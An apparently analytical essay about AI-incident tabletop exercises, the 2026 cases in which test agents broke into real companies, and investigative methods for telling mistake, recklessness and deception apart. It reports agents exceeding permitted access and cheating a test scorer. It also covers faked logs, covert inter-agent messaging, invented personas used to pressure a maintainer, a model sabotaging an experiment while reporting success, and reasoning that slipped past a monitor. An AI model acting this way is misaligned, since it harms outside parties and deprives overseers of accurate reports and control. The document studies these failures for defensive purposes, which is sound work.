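In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticizes these rehearsals for repeating thirty years of cybersecurity politics. In Lawson's account, planners treat a catastrophe as inevitable, and news media then treat the planners' scenario as evidence of the threat. Exercises about intent could mislead people in a similar way. If designers choose deception as the hidden truth because it makes for a dramatic debrief, participants may conclude that AI agents often deceive people. The facilitator should tell them that the exercise's ending is not evidence of how often this happens.

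### Exercises that leave the cause open

At least one strategy game, the AI Futures tabletop exercise, does hide the AI's goals. One player acts as the AI and draws its goals from a set that includes aligned goals (roughly, wanting what its developers intended), misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The other players may have to infer the goals from what the AI says and does. The exercise shows that an unclear motive can work in a game. But a person improvises the AI's behavior, and the players are dealing with a far more powerful system than the agent that deleted the backups. They get little practice in reading the kinds of records an engineer would have.

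A commercial scenario comes closer to those records. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is about a 35-person company that sells booking software to hotels. Overnight, its AI support agent changes 19 customers' reservations. Participants play the company's engineers and managers, and have to find out whether someone tricked or hijacked the agent, or whether it is broken. The facilitator releases clues over 90 minutes. Synergetic doesn't label the clues, but they fit the five explanations roughly as follows.

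| Minutes after the first alert | What participants learn | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The agent made 214 changes under one support ticket, in which a customer mentioned "the other properties in my group". | Misread task, or an outside hijack if the customer meant to trick the agent |
| 20 | If a request leaves out the customer's ID, the company's software returns records for every customer. | Setup error |
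| 45 | The supplier announced an update to the agent's underlying model the evening before. | Possibly a misread task by the new version |
| 60 | Someone had used the agent's credential from an outside address, almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed, to export guest records. | Outside hijack |
| 75 | A former contractor's account had created a second credential with the same name eleven days earlier. | Outside hijack |

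The questions between the clues are good. After the second clue, the facilitator asks whether the team has enough evidence to call this a bug and what would make it something else, so participants have to name the evidence that would change their minds before they see it. When they learn of the model update, an engineer starts drafting a note blaming the supplier, and the facilitator asks what evidence the team would need before sending it. Later they have to decide whether to revoke the credentials, which would stop the damage but destroy a lead. The ground rules state that some reports will turn out to be wrong but that the narrator never misleads anyone.

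Participants hardly discuss reckless task pursuit or deception by the agent, because none of the clues are about its reasoning. From the sixtieth minute, they mostly ask who held the credential, so even this scenario returns to the question of who acted. The export doesn't explain the changed reservations, though. The company may have had both an intruder and a faulty agent that night, which a team that has just found an intruder could easily miss. A designer could bring back the question of the agent's motive by adding one record, such as a line from its chain of thought in which it notices that the hotels have different owners and then continues.

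### The case for a plainly hostile AI

Planners have good reasons to make the AI's hostility obvious. RAND chose a two-hour format with no preparation so that it could repeat each exercise with many groups. With twelve participants, that leaves less than ten minutes each after the briefings. If participants also had to read logs and debate motive, they would have little time left to make decisions.

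Much of what participants learn from exercises also has nothing to do with motive. The Robot Insurgency groups didn't know which systems the government could shut down or how it would coordinate with the companies that run them. One group realized that the agents might have compromised the communications it needed for its response. These problems would matter just as much if the AI had merely malfunctioned, and a group that spent its two hours on the agent's motive might never discover them.

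An obviously hostile AI can also defeat experienced people. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes a participant's account of an exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, a fictional forecast of how advanced AI might develop. The AI "went conspicuously rogue", and the players took a few months to shut it down internationally and unplug the servers. By then, copies were hidden on a few computers elsewhere, and the players concluded that they had lost. This is one person's memory of a game whose outcome the players judged themselves, but it suggests that a group should make sure it can contain an obvious threat before it practices on a subtle one.

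These arguments are convincing for a group's first exercise and for any exercise meant to test coordination. They are weaker for engineers, who will have to read the logs in a real incident, and for groups that have already fixed their contact lists. People who have rehearsed only with hostile AIs may also come to assume that an AI is hostile, though none of these exercises tested for that.

Senior officials could practice judging intent without reading any logs, because in a real crisis they would mostly hear from advisers who had read them. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, for example, the facilitator could replace the statement that the agents have no known motive with two short assessments. In the first, the developer thinks the agents are still carrying out a task that someone gave them and would stop if a message withdrew it. In the second, an intelligence agency thinks they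 are hiding their real aim and would use any message to learn what the government knows. Each adviser cites one piece of evidence, and the participants decide whether to send the message. This might take fifteen minutes. It would fit naturally into the future runs RAND is considering, in which participants can rapidly analyze the attack.

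## The 2026 incidents in which the account of intent changed

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to judge a model's intent in real incidents, often within days. Several published an explanation of the model's behavior and later replaced or heavily revised it. In three cases, the public record is detailed enough to follow the changes. All three began in cybersecurity tests, in which testers switch off some of a model's safeguards and tell it to break into a computer, so some of the behavior that looked hostile was what the testers had asked for.

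### Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its own test records for similar incidents. It began on July 23, found three by the next day and started notifying the affected organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

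Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other, and the models did have internet access. Anthropic also set no limits on where the models could look.

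Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, searched for its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in, took credentials and other data, and eventually wrote in its chain of thought that the company was real, but continued anyway. In two of those runs, it justified continuing by reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository so that its fictional target would install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognize the authorities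 that vouched for the websites it visited, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the scene. When automatic malware scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

The third model was an internal research prototype. Its target machine shut down partway through the exercise, so it searched elsewhere. It decided that the internet it had reached was a replica and broke into a real company's systems. Much later, it recognized that the company was real, declared it out of scope, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

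In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the program around the model). Of the five explanations, this is nearest to a setup error. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated, because people had told them so. Anthropic saw no sign that any model had a goal of its own. It was cautiously encouraged that only the newest model stopped, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

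On September 9, Anthropic judged the same behavior misaligned and attributed it to biased reasoning and recklessness. It said its first assessment was flawed because, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the second assessment, its investigators read the transcripts more closely, reran the models from points partway through with altered evidence, and examined the models' internal activity.

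In July, Opus 4.7 had looked worst because it alone had kept attacking after it recognized a real target. Under the new verdict in September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had described its situation correctly, and its mistake was to assume without checking that it had permission. Reruns suggested that Opus 4.7 would often have stopped if it had seen signs that it lacked permission, while Mythos 5 would have ignored almost anything except an explicit statement that the internet was real. They also suggested that the prototype had stopped partly by luck.

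The less worrying model wrote the more alarming sentence, which is awkward for responders. They can check an agent's claim that "this company is real, and I am allowed to attack it" with a phone call, but an agent that keeps writing "this is a simulation" produces pages of text that support an innocent explanation. Anthropic found that one of its automatic chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning.

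Anthropic kept part of its original account. It still found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, and it still believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been sealed off. The open internet connection therefore contributed to the incidents under either account. The two accounts differ on the main cause, which depends on whether a careful contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. Anthropic had nearly answered that question in July, and its remarks already counted against a setup error. Mythos 5 had gone as far as trying to raise money for a phone number that it needed to register an account, and Anthropic remarked that a human participant would probably have realized from such lengths that this was no longer just a test.

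It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. But some of its answers to later questions contradicted each other, and its internal activity weakly suggested doubts it never expressed.

While assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Its findings could change the account of intent again, so it is worth checking them before basing a scenario on these incidents.

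### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, but they didn't know which model was involved and had no record of what anyone had told it to do. They guessed that someone had either got around a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. They wrote of an attacker "bound by no usage policy", worked to separate real damage from "decoy activity", and reported the case to law enforcement.

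That was a sensible reading of the evidence they had, because a person normally directs an intruder that uses stolen credentials and does a lot in a weekend. The agents' instructions and chains of thought would have shown that this reading was wrong, but those records belonged to another company, which did not yet know it was involved.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own hacking tests, but they did not connect it to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to a technical report OpenAI published later, on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

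OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that the intruders were its models. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a "rather narrow testing goal", breaking into Hugging Face to get the answers. In five days, the public account of the intruders' intent had changed from hostile attack to cheating on a test.

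The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word "rogue", which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and quoted the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?" Someone who asks this already suspects that the model noticed a problem and found a reason to continue anyway. OpenAI's announcement did not answer the question. It described what the models were trying to do, but people also needed to know what the models had disregarded to tell whether they had misread the task or acted recklessly.

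Hugging Face had published a 23-page reconstruction of the attack by July 29, but a detailed account of the agents' reasons did not appear until August 26, when METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

Agents meant to work in isolation found a way to leave notes for each other in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, so only a small share used the board.

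The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their activity records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

Many of the agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR based its conclusion about awareness partly on a scan of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody knows what share of the agents understood this. But the investigators saw no agent that concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. A few agents declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a person,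 but none did.

METR's findings and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came out the same day, contain some support for each of the five explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|
| Setup error | Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. |
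| Misread task | Agents believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. |
| Reckless task pursuit | Agents wrote that the attack was outside their scope and joined it anyway. |
| Deception for a goal of its own | Agents faked entries in about 7% of the activity records that METR examined. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. |
| Outside hijack | Agents took orders from other agents that had no authority over them. One paused because it thought the action would do unauthorized harm, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". |

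Reckless task pursuit is still the most plausible main cause. The agents faked records to fool the scorer they imagined, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to fool people. The orders on the board came from agents in the same batch of tests, so "outside" doesn't quite describe them. The sacrifices are the hardest part to explain, because an agent that ruins its own run so that others can learn how to cheat is no longer pursuing the task anyone gave it. One could argue that the group as a whole was still trying to pass the test. OpenAI named adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident, along with cheating for a higher score, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks and communicating without authorization.

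METR's understanding changed as it got more data. On the first two visits, the researchers worked with up to about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and learned for the first time that agents had succeeded in faking some records. An earlier scan for deception had missed this. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", part of an agent's name, for a stage of some project.

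Even the final version is less certain than its numbers make it seem. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The researchers also couldn't question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

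OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared system. Responders found that the system had been taken over. They closed the hole, wiping the board as a side effect, and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents had a new board running by the next day and were inside Hugging Face by July 11. The responders seem to have treated each episode as a weakness to repair, and the leaders in charge didn't understand what the messages between agents meant.

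### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network used to hide where traffic comes from. The team running the test was able to respond without first working out the agent's motive. It began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

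AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, described 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes to accept, to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

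AISI had reasons to blame its own setup. It had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so AISI concluded that the setup didn't fully explain the behavior. It thought the agent had acted to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product.

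AISI was much more careful about what the agent had believed. It reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", but said that its analysis so far gave a "mixed picture" and that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* was less cautious, describing "a heap of deception". The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' models were.

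In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller assessment. During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas" and said they were simulated. The investigators asked whether it could reasonably have inferred this from what it had seen, and found that its reasons were often invalid. For example, it concluded that the software project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The investigators concluded that the evidence pointed to biased reasoning. In later simulations, the model often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people. AISI is sharing its records with METR for an independent review.

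The November verdict makes the fake identities harder to classify. The agent was lying to someone it thought fictional if it took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, but trying to deceive a real person if it knew the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues leave open how far the agent believed its own claims, but they show that it had poor grounds for them. That is enough to call the agent reckless, but not to show that it knowingly deceived a human being, which a lawyer might need to establish when deciding whether to report deception.

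AISI's first report has held up better than Anthropic's, mainly because AISI separated what the agent did from what the agent believed. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because AISI published after both companies and could learn from the reaction to their reports. Inventing people is also harder to mistake for an honest error than attacking a company that happens to share the target's name.

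### What a scenario writer can take from the three cases

Some of the most important clues were available from the start. Anthropic's July report already quoted the "NOT okay" line and stated that Opus 4.7 had "rationalized" in two runs and that Mythos 5 had convinced itself it was in a simulation. Anthropic was therefore the first to describe rationalization in these incidents, yet it classified them as mostly operational failures. It lacked a reason to give those lines more weight than everything else the models had written. A designer can recreate this situation by putting the decisive line in the first batch of records, next to an innocent explanation that is also true. In the storage case, the agent might write at 2:08 that someone could need these backups, and at 2:09 that the folder is probably a test copy. The company does keep test copies in the next folder.

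Other clues appeared weeks before the harm and looked like maintenance problems. An exercise could begin with one of these, such as an overloaded internal server that staff trace to an AI agent's unusual file traffic. Participants decide whether to stop the agent while a deadline approaches and a colleague advises them that they don't need to. The main incident then starts two weeks later in the scenario. Participants who let the agent run will have a reason to defend their earlier explanation when they have to decide whether it still holds.

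Both premature verdicts went further than the records could support. Hugging Face inferred an attacker from records of actions, and Anthropic inferred beliefs from records of statements. Publishing early was reasonable because other organizations needed the warning, but Anthropic could have announced the same facts on July 30 and added that it didn't yet know what the models had believed. Designers can give participants the same problem by demanding a public statement within the first hour, then releasing a record that contradicts any claim about belief but not a plain description of events.

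Investigators changed their minds for several reasons, and each suggests a way to design an exercise. At OpenAI and Hugging Face, they matched records that two organizations had held separately. A designer can divide participants into a victim and a developer, give each half of the evidence, and time how long they take to compare credentials. At METR, investigators obtained a more complete set of transcripts. In an exercise, the first batch of transcripts could come from an engineer who searched only for signs of a break-in, so it would show plenty of hacking but very little of the reasoning that led to it.

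Anthropic and AISI also learned a lot by rerunning their models, which takes time and requires access to the model. This creates a dilemma that would work well late in an exercise. If participants lock the model away completely, as OpenAI did, they prevent further harm but may lose the best way to find out why it acted. They could instead keep a copy in a sealed environment for a few investigators, but after these incidents some participants will not trust the seal.

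Designers should not assume the three cases are typical. All three come from hacking tests with weakened safeguards, and Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The cases are almost no evidence of how often an agent that manages cloud storage would be reckless. They also all ended with verdicts close to recklessness, so participants who follow the news may guess that answer before they open a log. A group that runs several exercises should therefore vary the hidden truth and sometimes choose a mundane one, such as a wrong line in a configuration file. To see what a real record looks like, designers can study the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has released. It contains almost 1,900 actions, most of them tedious, so an inject that contains only the revealing lines will not resemble it.

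## Tests that help tell mistake, recklessness and deception apart

In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model calls its surroundings simulated in more than 200 steps. An honest mistake, a convenient belief and a lie could all produce those words, so reading more of them doesn't help much. Investigators need tests whose results differ depending on which explanation is true.

The strength of such a test is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a reckless agent would write "probably a test copy" before deleting backups in 60% of runs, and an honestly mistaken one in 20%. Finding that line then favors recklessness by a ratio of 3. If both would write it in 60% of runs, the ratio is 1 and the line doesn't help distinguish them, however bad it looks. Nobody knows these percentages for a real agent, but a responder can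 still ask whether the same clue would be there if the other explanation were true. That requires having another explanation in mind. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on establishing whether a model's behavior comes from malign intent, therefore starts its investigations by generating hypotheses.

### Reading the chain of thought

The easiest test is to read what the model wrote just before the harmful action and compare it with what the model had just seen. After a setup error, the model's reasoning should refer to the faulty instruction. After a hijack, it should refer to the text the outsider planted, though there may be no reasoning at all if the outsider used a stolen password instead. A model that misread its task should show no sign of having noticed contrary evidence, while a reckless one may notice it and find a reason to continue.

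Deception is sometimes easy to spot. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI lab where it had objected to an experiment and been overruled. The model reasoned that canceling the job would alert people, and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It replaced the experiment's input file with zeros and reported that the experiment had run successfully. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs.

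A model doesn't write down everything that affects its actions, so a lack of doubt in its written reasoning proves little. A reckless model can fail to mention a problem it noticed, just as a model that never saw the problem would. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident with several models, they found that, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

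The reasoning can also persuade whoever reads it. The Anthropic monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Responders should probably read the actions before the reasoning. They still need the reasoning, because the same monitor would probably have missed the research prototype's break-in if the prototype hadn't written about the harm it was doing.

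Responders outside the developer may get only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model. In AISI's replays, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts with summaries contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the summarizing model was refusing, while the agent carried on. If so, these refusals aren't evidence that the agent had good intentions.

### Checking the model's reasons

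A responder can test each reason the model gives without running anything. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the software maintainer in the AISI incident was real, and judged 15 kinds of justification in the answers to be clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used 14 of them. The 15 kinds fall into roughly five groups.

| What is wrong with the reason | Examples, with the share of Mythos 5's answers that used them |
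|---|---|
| A real person would look the same | The project has an instruction file for an AI coding assistant (90%). The maintainer's profile mentions AI tools (83%) or invites contributions (49%). The maintainer approves their own changes within minutes (45%). Few people have downloaded the software (43%). |
| The fact has nothing to do with the maintainer | Machines in the exercise looked up common internet services (86%). The maintainer is missing from the list of forbidden targets (under 1%). |
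| The argument assumes its conclusion | The exercise must have a solution (34%). Other routes are blocked (26%). A proper exercise would never allow an attack on a stranger (17%). |
| The model created the evidence itself | The project matches the exercise's theme, though the model had searched for that theme (21%). The model cites a message it had posted (2%). |
| The evidence points the other way, or nowhere | The date is 2026, which it was (12%). Independent sources agree with each other (1%). |

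Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as a sign of biased reasoning, since ordinary confusion should produce some errors in the other direction. But someone who has sincerely reached a wrong conclusion will also mostly offer bad reasons for that conclusion, which weakens their argument. They also observe, more convincingly, that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so Mythos 5 probably didn't lack the ability to reason better.

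### Asking follow-up questions

Investigators can cut a transcript at any point, insert a question from a human and have the model answer. They work on a copy, so they can do this at hundreds of points without disturbing the live agent. A model that has made an honest mistake should give much the same answer however they ask, and change it when they point out the evidence against it.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at points throughout the transcript whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of answers. The rate fell to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. Later, the transcript grew too long and the program replaced it with the model's own summary, a step called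 compaction, after which the rate jumped to about 40%. The long record of its own activity may have made the model less likely to acknowledge the risk.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read the reply, in 27% of answers compared with 13% ordinarily. When it admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% without having seen any new evidence.

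Precise questions work better than general ones. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had authorization to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini, in the simulated lab, left its sabotage out of the routine report but disclosed the change when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file. In the storage case, "Who told you that these folders were in scope?" is therefore a better question than "Were you authorized?"

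A concession is still weak evidence of what the model believed at the time, because a model that tends to agree with its questioner would also concede. When Anthropic told the prototype that it had explained away signs that the situation was real and asked whether that was biased, the prototype at least partly agreed in every answer.

### Showing the evidence out of context

To test whether the evidence was just hard to interpret, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, alone, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized a result as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% were real.

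If the model had been unable to read the evidence, the fresh copies should have failed too. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. The original also had a legitimate reason for doubt, because people had told it that it was in a simulation. That reason weakens with each further sign that the internet is real, but it means the correct figure for the original wasn't necessarily 79%. The gap was smaller for the research prototype, whose copies judged 66% of the evidence real, against 31% for the prototype itself while it was actively investigating the question.

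Models also judge their own conduct differently when they review it as an outside observer. *Why did my model do that?* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as a continuation of its own run, but never when given the same record as an outside observer.

Neither result separates biased reasoning from deception, because a model that knew the truth and wrote something else would produce the same gap. The test can make an honest misreading a less likely explanation, and it doesn't need to involve the same model. Järviniemi and colleagues gave another model, Opus 5, only the actions and results from 25 replays and asked for the likelihood ratio, which shows whether the results made a link between the maintainer and the exercise more or less probable. Opus 5 found evidence against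 a link in 18 replays, no net evidence in six and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 had meanwhile become more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated.

### Rerunning the model from an edited transcript

Investigators can test intent directly by changing the facts or the instructions and seeing what the model does. They choose a point in the transcript shortly before the harm, change one thing, have the model continue from there many times and count how often it still takes the harmful action. Another model usually simulates the results of its actions, so nothing reaches the real world.

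Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. This raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model went on acting outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. A model acting on an honest mistake should have become more cautious as its stated belief changed.

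When Anthropic made a blunter edit, inserting a line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This fits a model trying to finish the exercise better than one secretly trying to harm real systems.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. How well this worked depended heavily on when the reminder came.

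| Model turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's continued activity overrides an instruction. So a responder who tells a running agent to "stay in scope" and sees it comply should still cut its access.

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real. It went on to act against the real company in about 69% of unedited runs, and in 67% when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23% with a banner saying that access was not permitted, and nearly all of that activity was reading rather than changing anything. It fell to zero with a direct note from the operator. This pattern fits Opus 4.7's stated belief that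 the company was real and had agreed to take part.

Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have received after compaction, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and separately asked it about the situation. Once the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When they then added a section headed with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 30%.

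Other models' actions also contradicted their answers, though the size of the gap depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

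Reruns let investigators measure the outcome. In separate work on automated investigations, Anthropic treats the written explanations as possibly wrong and relies on whether an edit changed the behavior. *Why did my model do that?* found such edits the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but it also asks "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" A certificate, for example, might make a system look both more real and more valuable to attack. In a rerun, the model also continues from a transcript full of its own earlier misbehavior, which may push it toward more.

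Reruns also show that a single run can mislead. The prototype that stopped its attack on its own did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point, each up to ten actions long. In another variation, Anthropic gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and it used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the original run, much of what the model did after that discovery may have happened because it had no way to quit.

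### Simulating whole incidents

Investigators can test whether a behavior recurs by building new scenarios instead of replaying an old one. AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them several times each. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

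| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
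| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes the two zeros look rather different. GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier.

Some models suspected that the setting wasn't real, which can distort the rates in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it otherwise would. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than usual. The newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their low rates may therefore reflect better behavior, better detection of tests, or both. Suspicion alone doesn't excuse an attack, because models can also suspect a simulation outside tests. OpenAI has found this in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

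Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested whether unclear instructions were to blame, using the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early trials. Adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the unsanctioned actions from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Most of the attacks therefore depended on the instructions lacking that line, which is some evidence for a misread task or a setup error.

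Other results from the same ten scenarios look more like recklessness. In 82% of runs, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. When an agent asks for permission and then accepts a meaningless reply as approval, its log will make it look more responsible than it was.

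### Reading internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Investigators with access to them can look for signs of reasoning that the model never wrote down. The activations should broadly agree with the model's words if it was honestly mistaken, but if it was lying, they might show that it had information contradicting its statement.

Anthropic used two tools on Mythos 5. The first compares one of the model's activations with those that typically come before a given word. It detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in comparable text. The second tool translates an activation into a paragraph of ordinary language. Of 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, 44 had a translation suggesting that something was real.

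These results are suggestive at best, because the first tool yields only scores for single words and the second can produce made-up content. Anthropic also found signs of rationalization behind 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. A damning-sounding translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

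Anthropic trusts activations less than the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, because researchers have less experience interpreting them. Activations should in principle be the best evidence of deception, since they don't depend on the model's honesty, but for now a responder should treat an activation reading as a reason to run another test.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

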